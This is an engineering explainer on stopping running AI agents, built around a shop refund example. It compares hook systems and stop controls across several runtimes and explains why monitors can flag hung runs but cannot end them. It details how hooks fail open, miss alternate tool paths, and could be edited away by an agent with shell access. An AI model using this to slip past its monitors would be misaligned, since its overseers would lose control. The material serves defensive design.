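# Stopping a running AI agent: what monitoring hooks can see, what they cannot stop, and what the runtime must expose

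## What are the parts of a running agent, and what does it mean to stop one?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It outputs requests for operations, such as searching a database or sending an e-mail, receives the results, and continues from there. The model only produces text, so a second program, called the runtime, has to send it instructions, read its replies, carry out the requested operations and return the results. Much of the literature calls the runtime a harness, and developers often call it an agent framework. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from its start to a recorded end.

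People stop runs fairly often. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) counted 320 completed pieces of work and 40 that the person had stopped, in the logs of a single user of Crewroom, a desktop runtime that Joshi built. Joshi treats these figures as lower bounds. A stop button used this often should have a clear meaning, but "stopped" can mean at least four things, depending on which parts of the agent the button reaches.

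### The loop

For example, an online shop might run a support agent with three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one sends e-mails. A separate program, the monitor, watches each run and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A person on call, the operator, has the authority to press Stop.

A customer writes that a lamp she bought for €48 arrived broken. The runtime combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of the three tools and her message into a request, and sends it to the provider, the company whose servers run the model. The reply comes back piece by piece. It contains either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the runtime carry out an operation. Here it contains a call to look up the order. The runtime runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The next reply contains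 calls to issue a refund and send an e-mail. This loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and the customer sees that reply as the answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program on the user's machine sends a web request to the provider, reads the model's streamed reply, runs the command in it, appends the output and sends another request. By default, nothing outside the model has to end this cycle. Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models sets no default limit on the number of rounds or the money spent, although developers can set one (*How the agent loop works*).

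The model never carries out actions itself. *Agentao* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, makes this separation its central property. The model may propose an action, and the runtime determines whether and how it happens. A runtime can therefore stop the model's output without stopping the action, or the reverse.

One reply can also contain several tool calls. Anthropic's kit can run calls that only read data at the same time, but it runs calls that change something one after another. It assumes that a developer's own tools change something unless the developer marks them as read-only. So if a single reply contains both the refund call and the e-mail call, the e-mail call starts only after the refund call finishes. In other runtimes that Joshi tested by hand, calls that only read data began before the model had finished writing its reply.

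The word "turn" has no settled meaning, which can mislead an operator. Bolin and Joshi use it for everything between a user's message and the moment the agent hands control back, which may include dozens of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation uses it for a single round trip between model and tools. A control labelled "stop after this turn" could therefore take effect after one tool call or after fifty. Joshi's term "step", which means one request to the model plus the tool work that follows it, is safer.

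### Where each part runs

Researchers do not agree on a list of parts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides the runtime into eight components, including a permission model and a component for checkpoints, retries and timeouts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists six. Knowing which machine each piece of work runs on is more useful to someone who wants to stop a run, because a command that ends a program on one machine does nothing to a program on another.

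| Part | Where it runs | What it does in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's servers | Writes the replies and asks for tool calls |
| Runtime process | The shop's server (elsewhere, a user's laptop or a vendor's cloud) | Runs the loop, keeps the log, starts tools |
| Tool processes | Often programs that the runtime starts on its own machine; sometimes inside the runtime or in a separate container | Look up the order, request the refund, send the e-mail |
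| Remote services | Machines that belong to other teams or companies | Hold the orders, move the money, deliver the mail |
| Operator's screen | A browser, terminal or phone | Shows the state of the run and carries the Stop button |

When a user presses the stop button, the request may have to pass through several processes. In the desktop runtime Joshi describes, the window passes messages to a host process, which passes them to an engine that runs the loop. The engine starts most tools as separate programs. A command-line agent combines the host and the engine in one process, so the request passes through fewer processes, but the tools are still separate.

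Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post on the company's hosted agent service, describes a wider split. The first version kept everything in one container, an isolated environment on a server. The later version has three parts that can fail independently: the session, a log of everything that happened; the harness, which runs the loop; and the sandbox, where Claude runs code. Calls to many outside services go through a proxy that fetches the credentials, so the harness never holds them.

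Remote services are the hardest part to reach. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing the state of agents, divides an agent's surroundings into local machine state, such as files and running processes, and state held by external network services. Deleting the container removes only the local state. Bolin reports a similar boundary in Codex, whose sandbox confines only its own shell tool. Tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to an agent, have to enforce their own limits. In the shop, the payment service is external, so deleting the agent's container does not remove the state it holds.

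### Hooks, monitors, control primitives and handles

A hook is code that the runtime calls at a fixed point in the loop, such as just before it starts a tool. Some hooks are only notified of what is happening, while others can stop the runtime from starting the tool. The blocking hooks described in Anthropic's documentation act before a tool call runs, so they cannot block a refund that is already in progress.

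A monitor is a program that watches runs, from inside the runtime or from another machine, and raises alarms. The shop's monitor receives a copy of every tool call through a hook and compares each refund with the price of the order. A monitor can check only the data it receives. Anthropic's engineers ran into this limit with the early version of their hosted service, when their only view into a stuck session was a stream of events. They couldn't tell from the stream whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container.

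A control primitive is an operation the runtime offers for changing a run's execution, such as pause, cancel or kill. If the runtime offers none, or offers them only to the person at the screen, the monitor can raise alarms but cannot stop the run.

To use a control primitive, the monitor also needs a handle, which is a reference it can use to act on one particular run. In the log line "run 7c2, refund requested", the label 7c2 identifies the run, but it is a handle only if the runtime accepts a command such as "cancel 7c2" from whoever holds it. A handle may work for only some operations. In Anthropic's hosted design, a fresh harness can use a session's identifier to fetch the log and resume after a crash, but that doesn't show whether the same identifier can be used to end the session.

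### Four meanings of "stopped"

An operator who sees the word "stopped" might take it in any of these senses. Each includes the ones above it.

1. The model writes no more.
2. No new tool call starts.
3. Tool work that was already running has ended.
4. No further effect can land, an effect being a change in the outside world that the tool cannot take back by itself.

The shop example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the model misreads the price of the lamp and requests a €480 refund, along with an e-mail to the customer confirming it. The shop's refund tool places a job in the payment service's queue, which the service empties every two minutes. The times below are invented but realistic.

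| Seconds | What happens | What has become true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's reply ends with two tool calls, the refund and the e-mail | |
| 1 | The runtime starts the refund tool; the e-mail waits in line | |
| 2 | The refund tool places its job in the payment service's queue and waits for confirmation | |
| 5 | The monitor sees €480 against an order of €48 and alerts the operator | |
| 55 | The operator presses Stop; the runtime sends nothing more to the model and the screen shows "stopped" | The model writes no more |
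| 60 | The refund tool gives up waiting and exits; the runtime starts the e-mail tool | No new tool call starts after this one |
| 62 | The e-mail tool hands the message to the mail server and exits | Running tool work has ended |
| 120 | The payment service empties its queue and sends €480 | No further effect can land |

The screen was correct at 55 seconds, since the model had finished writing. The customer still received an email seven seconds later, and the money left at 65 seconds. The stop latency, the time from the button press until nothing more can happen, was therefore 65 seconds.

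The e-mail went out because this runtime checks for a stop request only once per step. Joshi lists this as one of two common designs. It adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop request. The other design checks before every tool start and every request to the model. Even then, an open approval request can let a tool start after the stop. If the shop required a team leader to approve large refunds, and a request stayed on the leader's phone after the stop, a late tap on "Allow" could start the refund. Joshi's rule for a correct stop therefore also requires the runtime to withdraw every open approval request.

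An agent's loop can stop while work it started continues. Joshi had Crewroom run a 30-second command and, after four seconds, sent Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program in a terminal. Crewroom immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. Crewroom waited for it to finish, then exited with the code for success. This happened in all three trials, and Crewroom sent no further requests to the model in any of them. In a single trial of a related fault, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds.

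Joshi tested their own program in its non-interactive mode, with a script in place of a real model, so the trials don't show how common the fault is. But one case is enough to show that a runtime can report that work has ended when it has not.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the strongest of the four meanings as its standard, under which the run may have no further effects once the caller has seen the stop. It counts an effect as having happened once the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as when it hands over an e-mail for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. The job in the shop's queue is therefore not yet an effect, provided the refund tool could still withdraw it, but the transfer at 120 seconds is an effect and breaks the rule.

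Khan concedes that no vendor has formally specified this standard, which is implied by the names of the controls, the documentation and practitioners' advice. A maintainer could therefore object that nobody promised it. That seems a fair defence of the runtime's code, but it does little to help the operator, who pressed the button because of the money and had no reason to care whether the model was still writing.

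### Pause, cancel, kill and undo

Pausing a run holds it at a point from which it can later continue. Canceling it sends the running code a request to end itself, which works only if the code detects the request. Killing it ends a process from outside, whether or not its code responds to requests. Undoing means taking a further action to offset an effect that has already happened.

In the shop, these would give different results. A pause at 55 seconds would save the run's state, but the payment service, which isn't notified of the pause, would still process the jobs in its queue. A cancel might not take effect right away, because the refund tool is waiting for an answer at that moment and may not check for a cancel request until the wait is over. A kill would end the refund tool immediately but leave its job in the queue.

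Killing a process can also trigger a recovery. In Anthropic's hosted design, when a container dies, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude may choose to try again in a new container. If the harness dies, a new one can resume from the last event in the log. Most customers want this from a service that runs for hours, but an operator who kills the process behind a bad refund has to make sure that nothing restarts it. Crewroom is more cautious after a crash. It marks an interrupted call as having an unknown outcome and tells the model to check before repeating it. In Joshi's three trials of a hard kill, the 30-second command died along with the runtime, though it had survived Ctrl-C.

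How much an undo can achieve depends on the effect. Khan separates effects that a later action can compensate for from irreversible ones. The shop may be able to recover the €480 if the payment service allows a reversal or the customer agrees to send the money back. It cannot recall the e-mail telling her the refund was on its way, and can only send a correction.

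## What can a hook see, and what can it change?

The shop's monitor detected the €480 refund only after the job was in the payment service's queue. The same check could have prevented the refund if the runtime had called the hook before starting the tool and acted on the result. A hook's effect therefore depends on when the runtime calls it and how the runtime uses its return value.

### What the runtime does with the returned value

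The runtime ignores whatever an observation hook returns, so the hook is useful for logging or raising an alarm but cannot block anything. Docker's *Hooks*, the documentation for the Docker Agent runtime, describes one such hook, `turn_end`. The runtime calls it after every round with the model, however the round ended, and passes it a reason such as "error" or "canceled".

A gating hook returns a verdict on an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calls its `PreToolUse` hooks just before a tool starts. In the example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the model requests a shell command that deletes a directory. The runtime passes the command to a small script, which prints "deny". The runtime then drops the call and gives the model the reason. If the script prints nothing, the call still has to pass the usual permission checks.

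The effect of "allow" varies more between runtimes. In Docker Agent's `tool_guard` hook, it is only advice, and the permission rules still apply. In Azure SRE Agent, which investigates incidents in cloud systems, an "allow" from an administrator's script skips the tool access policies, including a policy that forbids the tool, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*. A later hook can still deny the call.

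Some hooks can change data. Docker Agent's `tool_input_transform` hook can replace a tool's arguments, so the shop could use it to lower a refund to the price of the order. Its `tool_response_transform` hook changes a tool's output before the model reads it. A change made after a check could let an unchecked request through, so Docker Agent runs `tool_input_transform` before the guards check the arguments. If an older type of hook changes the arguments later, Docker Agent runs the guards again on the new arguments.

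Other return values end the agent's work. In Claude Code, a hook can return `continue: false` to stop the agent entirely. Dreadnode's *Hooks* guide describes a Python agent framework in which a hook can return `Finish` to end the turn cleanly or `Fail` to end it with an error. The same return value can have different effects in different runtimes. In Docker Agent's `tool_guard`, `continue: false` rejects a single tool call and the agent keeps working, so a developer who copied a safety script from Claude Code would stop much less than they intended.

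Even a hook that can end the run can do so only when the runtime calls it, so a monitor cannot use it to stop the agent on demand. During a hang, the runtime usually calls no hooks.

### One refund, from the model request to the end of the run

Docker Agent calls `before_llm_call` before it sends the conversation to the model. A block at this point stops the run before the model has requested any refund. Docker uses this event to enforce a hard limit on the number of requests to the model. Claude Code has a similar checkpoint, `PostToolBatch`, which runs after all the tool calls from one reply have finished. A block there ends the loop before the next request to the model but doesn't undo the effects of earlier calls.

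When the model's reply arrives with the refund and e-mail calls, there is a short gap before either tool starts. Docker Agent calls `after_llm_call` in this gap, but the hook cannot block the tools. Dreadnode calls any hook attached to `GenerationStep` and waits for it to return before the next step. A `Fail` at this point should therefore keep both tools from starting, but it also ends the turn, so the customer doesn't get the correct refund.

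An older version of Dreadnode's documentation uses the same return value at the start of a tool call. One of its examples ends the run if the model requests a tool that deletes files. Another ends the run if the history contains more than two identical calls, a simple way to catch an agent that is repeating itself.

The best time for the shop's check is just before the tool starts, when the hook has the full arguments and the request has not left the shop. A script could look up the order, deny the €480 request and return "the order total is €48" as the reason. The model could then request the right amount. The e-mail is a separate tool call, so it gets its own check.

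A hook can do very little while a tool is running. None of Azure SRE Agent's four hook events covers this period. Claude Code has a narrow exception for tools on MCP servers. If the server requests input from the user partway through, a hook can decline on the user's behalf. Dreadnode sends a regular `Heartbeat` event during long steps and suggests using it to check for a cancel request. According to its guide, return values steer what happens next, but it is unclear whether a `Fail` returned on a heartbeat interrupts the tool or takes effect only after the tool finishes.

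After a tool has finished, a hook can keep the output from the model but cannot undo the effect. In Microsoft's example of a command that deletes files, a `PostToolUse` hook can flag or withhold the result, but the files are already gone. Anthropic likewise warns that replacing a tool's output changes only what Claude sees.

Withholding the output can make matters worse. If a hook hid the confirmation of the €480 refund, the model might treat the refund as failed and request another. It would be safer to tell the model that the money is on its way and to block the next refund before it starts.

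In Claude Code and Azure SRE Agent, the `Stop` hook fires when the agent is about to finish, and a block makes the agent continue with the hook's reason as its next instruction. The name is easy to misread, and an operator who blocked this event to halt a run would prolong it. Claude Code overrides the hook after eight continuations in a row, but the count restarts whenever Claude calls a tool. Azure SRE Agent allows three rejections by default when a language model gives the verdict. It sets no such limit for scripts, so a script that always rejects will keep the agent working until it runs out of turns.

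Stopping a run by hand can also prevent its hooks from running. In Claude Code, pressing Esc during a tool call also cancels the after-tool hooks, and the `Stop` event does not fire after an interruption. A log that depends on these hooks may therefore have a gap at the point an investigator wants to read. Docker Agent lets `turn_end` hooks finish even after Ctrl-C, subject to their time limits, so a monitor can at least record that someone canceled the round.

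### Four runtimes compared

Docker's documentation lists 32 events and marks 16 of them as able to block. One of these is `post_tool_use`, which runs after the tool has finished and so can only block what follows. The other 16 are marked as unable to block, but one of them, `tool_response_transform`, can still rewrite everything the model learns about the tool's result. Thirteen of those 16 also cannot rewrite data or add text to the conversation, so they are strictly observation hooks.

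The table below covers the events that matter most to someone who wants to stop a run. The last column gives the default behavior.

| Runtime | Event | Can it block? | Can it end the run? | If the hook crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent | `before_llm_call` | Yes, the model request | Yes | The runtime warns and sends the request |
| | `tool_guard` | Yes, the tool call | No, it rejects only that call | The runtime blocks the call |
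| | `post_tool_use` | Not the tool, which has finished | A block ends the turn | The runtime warns and carries on |
| | `turn_end` | No | No | The runtime warns and carries on |
| Claude Code | `PreToolUse` | Yes, the tool call | Yes, with `continue: false` | The call goes on to the normal permission checks |
| | `PostToolUse` | Not the tool, but it can replace the output | Yes, with `continue: false` | The run carries on |
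| | `Stop` | Yes, the ending | A block prolongs the run | The agent finishes |
| Azure SRE Agent | `PreToolUse` | Yes, the tool call | Microsoft lists no way to do so | The call goes ahead |
| | `PostToolUse` | Only the return of the result to the model | Microsoft lists no way to do so | The result goes through |
| | `Stop` | Yes, the ending | A rejection prolongs the run | The agent finishes |
| Dreadnode | `GenerationStep` | Only by ending the turn | `Finish` or `Fail` ends the turn | The guide gives no rule |
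| | `ToolStep` | Not the tool, which has finished | `Finish` or `Fail` ends the turn | The guide gives no rule |

### What happens when the hook itself fails

A check "fails open" if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and "fails closed" if the action is blocked. The four runtimes differ most in how they handle these failures. Docker Agent's guards fail closed regardless of how the developer configures them. Most hooks in Claude Code and all hooks in Azure SRE Agent fail open unless the developer changes the `onFailure` setting in Claude Code or `failMode` in Azure SRE Agent.

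Failing open makes sense for a hook that only writes a log, since few people would want a full disk to halt every agent in the company. But if a hook is supposed to prevent bad refunds, failing open removes that protection when the script crashes. Microsoft recommends failing open for logging and failing closed for security checks, which seems right. The drawback of failing closed is that if the shop's order database is down, the price check fails and no customer gets a refund.

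Small mistakes can also leave a hook unable to block anything. Claude Code treats exit code 2 as a block, but it treats exit code 1, the usual failure code, as an error that does not stop the action. If the path to a script is mistyped, the script never runs, and by default the tool call proceeds. In Azure SRE Agent, a hook that uses a language model must return its decision in a particular format. If it returns `{"decision": "block"}`, which is valid for a script, the runtime allows the action. Each of these hooks would look correctly installed in a settings file, so the only convincing check is to trigger a forbidden call, then break the hook on purpose and trigger the call again.

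### Slow hooks and background hooks

A hook that hangs can hold up the run until it times out. By default, Docker Agent gives each hook 60 seconds and Azure SRE Agent gives it 30. Claude Code allows script hooks 600 seconds on most events, and they fail open on timeout by default, so a stuck hook that checks refunds could delay one for ten minutes and then let it through. Docker Agent runs its rewriting hooks one after another, each with its own limit, so five stuck hooks could hold up one call for five minutes.

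The effect can spread beyond a single run if the hook shares the runtime's event loop, as Dreadnode's hooks do. An event loop is a single thread that switches between tasks whenever one of them pauses to wait. Suppose the price check queries the order database. If its author wrote it to pause during the query, only this run has to wait for the hook to return. If the author used an ordinary blocking call, the hook holds the thread while it waits, which freezes everything else on the loop, including other runs, other hooks and any code that would read a cancel request. A timeout that relies on the same loop cannot interrupt the call, because the timer needs the thread too.

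Claude Code and Docker Agent avoid this kind of freeze by starting script hooks as separate programs, but the run still has to wait for the hook's answer. Anthropic warns that a stuck hook on a user's message stalls the whole session, and it sets a shorter limit of 30 seconds for that event.

Developers can avoid the wait by running a hook in the background. With the setting `async: true`, Claude Code starts the script and continues immediately, so the hook can no longer block the action it was meant to check. In the shop, the refund tool takes one second to place its job in the queue. A background check that takes three seconds would always finish after that. Claude Code ignores a late "deny" and passes on only the hook's messages, on the next conversation turn.

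The same thing can happen by accident. If a gating script hands its check to a second program and exits, Claude Code stops reading the output shortly afterwards, so a later "deny" has no effect.

A sensible compromise is to make the runtime wait only for calls that can do harm. The runtimes with tool hooks let developers choose which tools trigger the hooks, so the shop could hold every refund for a price check while logging order lookups in the background.

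### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves a limit on checks of this kind. A monitor that watches a program's steps and terminates it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Such monitors include firewalls and most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems.

The formal definition is short. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if

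σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no later step can make the run acceptable. "The agent never refunds more than the price of the order" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does after the €480 refund can change the fact that it broke the rule. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an unanswered customer might still get one in the next step.

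The proof follows from what the monitor can observe. It sees only the current run, so the rule must apply to each run on its own. This excludes some privacy rules, since whether a reply leaks a secret can depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot see the future. If it rejects a partial run, it must reject every continuation, because the run might end before a later step repairs the problem. It must also reach a verdict after a finite number of steps. Basin (2012) summarizes the result as two conditions: compliance can be determined from the sequence of actions alone, and no opening part of a compliant run contains a violation.

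Ending a run can therefore prevent bad actions but cannot produce good ones. Schneider's example is a seller who has been paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. In the shop, if a monitor ends the run after the refund but before the e-mail, the customer gets no message. A hook script is an ordinary program, so it could send the e-mail itself, but Schneider's limit would then no longer apply, because the script would be doing more than ending the run.

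The result also depends on timing. In Schneider's construction, the monitor receives each step before the program takes it, and the program proceeds only if the monitor permits it. An observation hook does not meet this condition even if the runtime calls it before the tool, because the runtime ignores its response. The hook may recognize an excessive refund as reliably as a gating hook would, but it enforces no rule, so something else has to act on the alarm.

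A hook that fires after a tool call and can end the run cannot enforce "no refund above the order price", because the first bad refund has already gone out. It can still enforce "no more than one such refund", provided that the runtime processes refunds one at a time and drops any waiting calls when the hook ends the run. This weaker rule may be good enough when the mistake is €480, but it is close to worthless for a tool that can delete the order database in one call.

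Schneider also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Agents can easily violate both assumptions. Schneider notes that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover all of them. Docker Agent skips its ordinary `pre_tool_use` hook when its settings approve a call automatically, so Docker tells developers to use `tool_guard` for mandatory checks. On Windows machines without Git Bash, Claude Code runs shell commands through PowerShell, so a hook that matches only the Bash tool never fires. If the shop's agent also had a shell and the payment service's password, it could issue refunds without calling the refund tool. If it could edit the hook's script, it could remove the check.

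Monitors cannot enforce even some safety properties. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can easily recognize a violation but cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit. Time limits in hooks therefore need care. Docker Agent can enforce a cap of 50 model requests from a hook, because it calls the hook before each request. It cannot enforce a two-minute cap in the same way, because the time may run out while a tool is running and no hook is called.

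## Why can a monitor flag a hung run and be unable to end it?

A run hangs when it has neither finished nor made progress for some time, usually because code is waiting for a response that never arrives. The runtime usually calls no hooks during that wait, so a gating hook cannot end it.

### A refund that never returns

Suppose another customer asks the shop for a refund, and the model requests the correct amount, €48. In this version of the shop, the refund tool sends its request directly to the payment service and waits for a reply with no time limit. The times are again invented.

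| Time | What happens | Does the runtime call a hook? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The model's reply ends with a refund call for €48 | Yes, the price check, which allows the call |
| 14:00:01 | The runtime starts the refund tool, which connects to the payment service and sends the request | No |
| 14:00:02 | The payment service accepts the connection and never answers | No |
| 14:05:00 | The monitor's timer finds five minutes without an event and raises an alarm | No |
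| 14:06:00 | The operator presses Stop, which sets a stop flag | No |
| 14:30:00 | The loop is still waiting for the tool and has not read the flag | No |

The alarm at 14:05 came from a timer outside the run. Many monitors have no such timer, because their code runs only when an event arrives. According to the documentation of SNAGLINE, a small open-source monitor for agents, detectors that depend on the agent's own events "can never see a hung host". SNAGLINE's optional idle-time check compares the timestamps of successive events, so it can't raise an alarm until the next event arrives. For the refund, that might be at 15:10 or never. The project recommends adding an external program that watches for silence.

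### What the monitor can try

At 14:05 the monitor has detected a problem with run 7c2. It can alert the operator, which is useful, but the operator needs time to react and may have no better controls than the monitor does.

The monitor can set a stop flag, a stored value that the agent's loop checks between steps. In a hung run, the current step has not ended, so the loop doesn't reach the check.

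The monitor can have a "deny" ready for the next hook, but the runtime last called a hook at 14:00:00 and won't call another until the refund tool returns.

A monitor can try to kill a process, but it needs permission on the shop's server and has to find the right process. If the refund tool runs inside the runtime, killing it means killing the runtime and every other customer's run in the same process. *Session stop*, a proposed extension to the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to editors and other programs, describes a similar problem with memory. Freeing one session's memory requires ending the whole process, which stops all the sessions in it. The proposal would add a command that stops a single session.

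These failures have different causes. To end the run, the monitor needs five things:

1. A trigger that does not depend on events, such as a timer outside the loop.
2. An address for the run, meaning a handle that the runtime accepts.
3. Authority to use that handle.
4. A listener that is not itself stuck, so that some part of the system can act on the command while the loop waits.
5. Confirmation that the run has ended.

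The monitor's developer can supply the timer. The rest has to come from the runtime or the people who administer it.

Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) argues that common tracing tools can show a stuck run but cannot cancel it. The gap is real, though Restate has an interest in pointing it out because it sells a runtime that can cancel runs. That runtime gives each request an identifier that stays valid through retries, crashes and new deployments, and a program can use the identifier to cancel or kill the run.

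Some teams deliberately don't give the monitor the power to stop a run. SNAGLINE can send serious alarms to a web address, and the reply can tell the agent to pause. Its developers advise users to protect that address as privileged infrastructure, because anyone who can reply from it can steer the agent. A team might reasonably prefer a monitor that only raises alarms, since a faulty monitor that can stop runs could shut down the whole support desk. The team then needs someone on call who can stop a run.

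The need to confirm that a run has stopped is easy to overlook because the screen often seems to confirm it already. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes a test that showed the same fault as Crewroom. After an operator pressed Stop, the browser showed a command as interrupted, but the operating system's process list showed it still running.

According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, clicking the stop button sends an event to the app that runs the agent. The app should then stop the work, clean up and tell the user that it has stopped. Because the button only sends the event, the work keeps running if the app hangs before handling it.

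### Stop flags that a hung run never reads

The agent platform in T-Systems' *Execution Management* has a stop button that immediately closes the stream of text to the user's browser. The server then sends a cancel signal to Temporal, the system that runs the agent's workflow. The workflow checks for the cancellation "at the next iteration boundary". The delay is small if each step takes a few seconds, but with the hung refund, the loop reaches the next boundary only if the payment service responds. The text stops in both cases, so the user can't tell from the screen whether the run has ended.

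T-Systems also provides a background job that checks every 30 seconds for runs that have exceeded their time limit, 30 minutes by default, and cancels them. It would find the refund run shortly after 14:30. However, the guide describes no way for a cancellation to reach the workflow other than the signal the button sends. If the job uses that signal too, it only adds a second request that the loop doesn't read.

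A stop flag can also expire before the agent reads it. Redis documents a command-line tool for teams of agents, `tt`, whose `kill` command sets a flag that the agent checks at the start of its next round and that expires after an hour. If the agent stayed hung for 70 minutes after the command, it would find no flag when it recovered and would continue working.

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, had the same fault in its `/stop` command. The command set a flag that a hung agent never read, and the conversation stayed locked indefinitely with "writing..." on the screen (teknium1, 2026, *fix(gateway): recover from hung agents*). Since the fix, `/stop` also removes the agent from the runtime's table of running agents, which unlocks the conversation.

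The user can then start again, but the stuck thread is still there because Python has no safe way to kill a thread. The runtime has also deleted its record of the thread, so a later stop command may have nothing to act on. If the payment service finally responded, the old thread could resume. It should then detect the flag and stop before doing anything else, but the refund might already have gone through.

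### A handle in the wrong process

Large services run several copies of a runtime and spread incoming requests among them. Suppose the refund run is on server A, but the operator's stop request reaches server B. Version 6 of Helix Agents, a framework for building agents, could not stop the run in this case. According to Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, each process kept its handles in a table in its own memory, so a handle worked on only one server. Server B would find no entry for the run and return the error `INTERRUPT_NOT_LOCAL`, even though the run existed and the operator had the authority to stop it.

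Version 7 writes the interrupt request to a shared store instead, so any server can accept it. Whichever process runs the loop reads the request at its next checkpoint. Helix Agents' *v6 to v7 Migration Guide* presents this as part of a larger redesign. In version 6, a run waiting for a person's answer stayed in one process's memory, and the answer had to reach that process. Long pauses therefore tied up resources and were fragile. In version 7, the run saves its state, and on most supported systems the loop can exit until the answer arrives.

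The new design gives the operator somewhere to send an interrupt, but the loop can't check for it while waiting on another service. If the operator sends an interrupt at 14:06:00 while the loop is waiting for the payment service, the server returns a timeout error after about ten seconds. The request stays in the store, and the loop will stop if it ever reaches a checkpoint. The error tells the operator that the stop is still unconfirmed, which a screen reading "stopped" would have hidden.

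Helix Agents aims to respond within a second. But for some of the systems it runs on, it gives the delay as less than one step, so the delay has no upper limit if a step never ends.

### When the only control is a restart

Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, reported that a user could not stop an agent in Antigravity, Google's coding environment. While the agent was running a command, the user typed a message telling it to stop. Antigravity queued the message behind the work it was meant to stop and showed the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". The user also found no working stop button.

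A reply on the forum advised the user to close and restart the whole application, which would kill its processes. If the agent was still stuck, the user could wait for a 30-second timeout and, if that failed too, delete the application's local record of the agent's work. This is one user's report, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A restart on a laptop delays one person and may lose some of their work, but on the shop's server it would interrupt every customer's run.

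Some runtimes can end a single run from outside. AWS's *Stop a running session* describes an operation that terminates one session on its hosted agent service, and lists "unresponsive or stalled sessions" among its uses. The command goes to the hosting service, so the agent's loop doesn't have to read it. The shop's monitor would still need permission to call the operation, and ending the session would not show whether the payment service had already sent the money.

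A runtime can also watch for stalls itself. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes an optional timer that aborts a round of conversation when the model's stream stalls. Cloudflare treats the abort as a recoverable interruption, so its recovery system normally continues or retries the work. That helps a customer waiting for an answer, but an operator who wants the run to end needs a separate command.

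### Why a loop is easier to break

An agent can also get stuck while still making tool calls. Suppose the model requests the same order lookup every three seconds without using the result. The runtime calls a hook before each lookup, so the shop can intervene each time. A gating hook could count identical calls, as Dreadnode's example does, and deny the fourth. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, a hook can raise an interrupt that stops the loop and returns control to the user.

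Even a simple stop flag works here, because the loop keeps returning to the point where it checks the flag. By default, SNAGLINE raises an alarm when the same action appears three times within 12 steps. A developer can have that alarm set the flag, so the agent stops at its next check.

A loop can be harder to detect than to break. An agent that changes one word in each search never repeats itself exactly, so SNAGLINE offers a second check that looks for a shortage of new actions. By default, it raises an alarm when fewer than 5% of actions are new in each of two consecutive 50-step windows. But an agent that repeatedly checks whether a delivery has arrived may be working as intended.

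SNAGLINE reports perfect detection on 76 test runs, but its developers generated the runs themselves, 40 with labeled failures and 36 healthy. The failures cover ten kinds of alarm, including loops and repeated errors, but not the idle-time alarm, so the result doesn't show whether SNAGLINE detects silent hangs.

Hooks cannot detect some loops. Restate gives the example of hundreds of agents that endlessly retry a tool after another team has shut down the service it depends on. If the retries happen inside the tool, the runtime registers one long tool call and runs no hooks between attempts. On the shop's monitor, that loop would look the same as the silent refund.

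### Why silence does not prove a hang

Even with all five things, a monitor still has to decide when to use them. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) studies networks with no limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. An observer in such a network cannot reliably distinguish a crashed process from one that is only "very slow", because in both cases no message has arrived so far.

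Chandra and Toueg therefore allow a failure detector to make mistakes and judge it by two properties. Completeness requires it to eventually suspect every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits its false suspicions of healthy processes. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

They also outline a practical method in which each process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If a message is late, the observer suspects the sender. If the message then arrives, the observer withdraws the suspicion and allows the sender more time in future. If delays have no limit, the observer could keep wrongly suspecting live processes forever. In many real systems, the allowed time eventually becomes long enough for the detector to be useful.

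Their model covers processes that stop permanently, so it applies to a hung run only by analogy. The shop's runtime is still running, and the refund could still succeed if the payment service answered at 14:40. But the same uncertainty applies to the monitor, because five minutes of silence could mean either a dead connection or a slow one.

A monitor could crudely remove the doubt by killing every silent run. Chandra and Toueg describe an earlier system, Isis, that similarly forced a process to crash if it wrongly suspected the process of having crashed, so the suspicion came true. The monitor's records would show that every run it flagged ended, so false alarms would be hard to find, although some of those runs might have been about to succeed.

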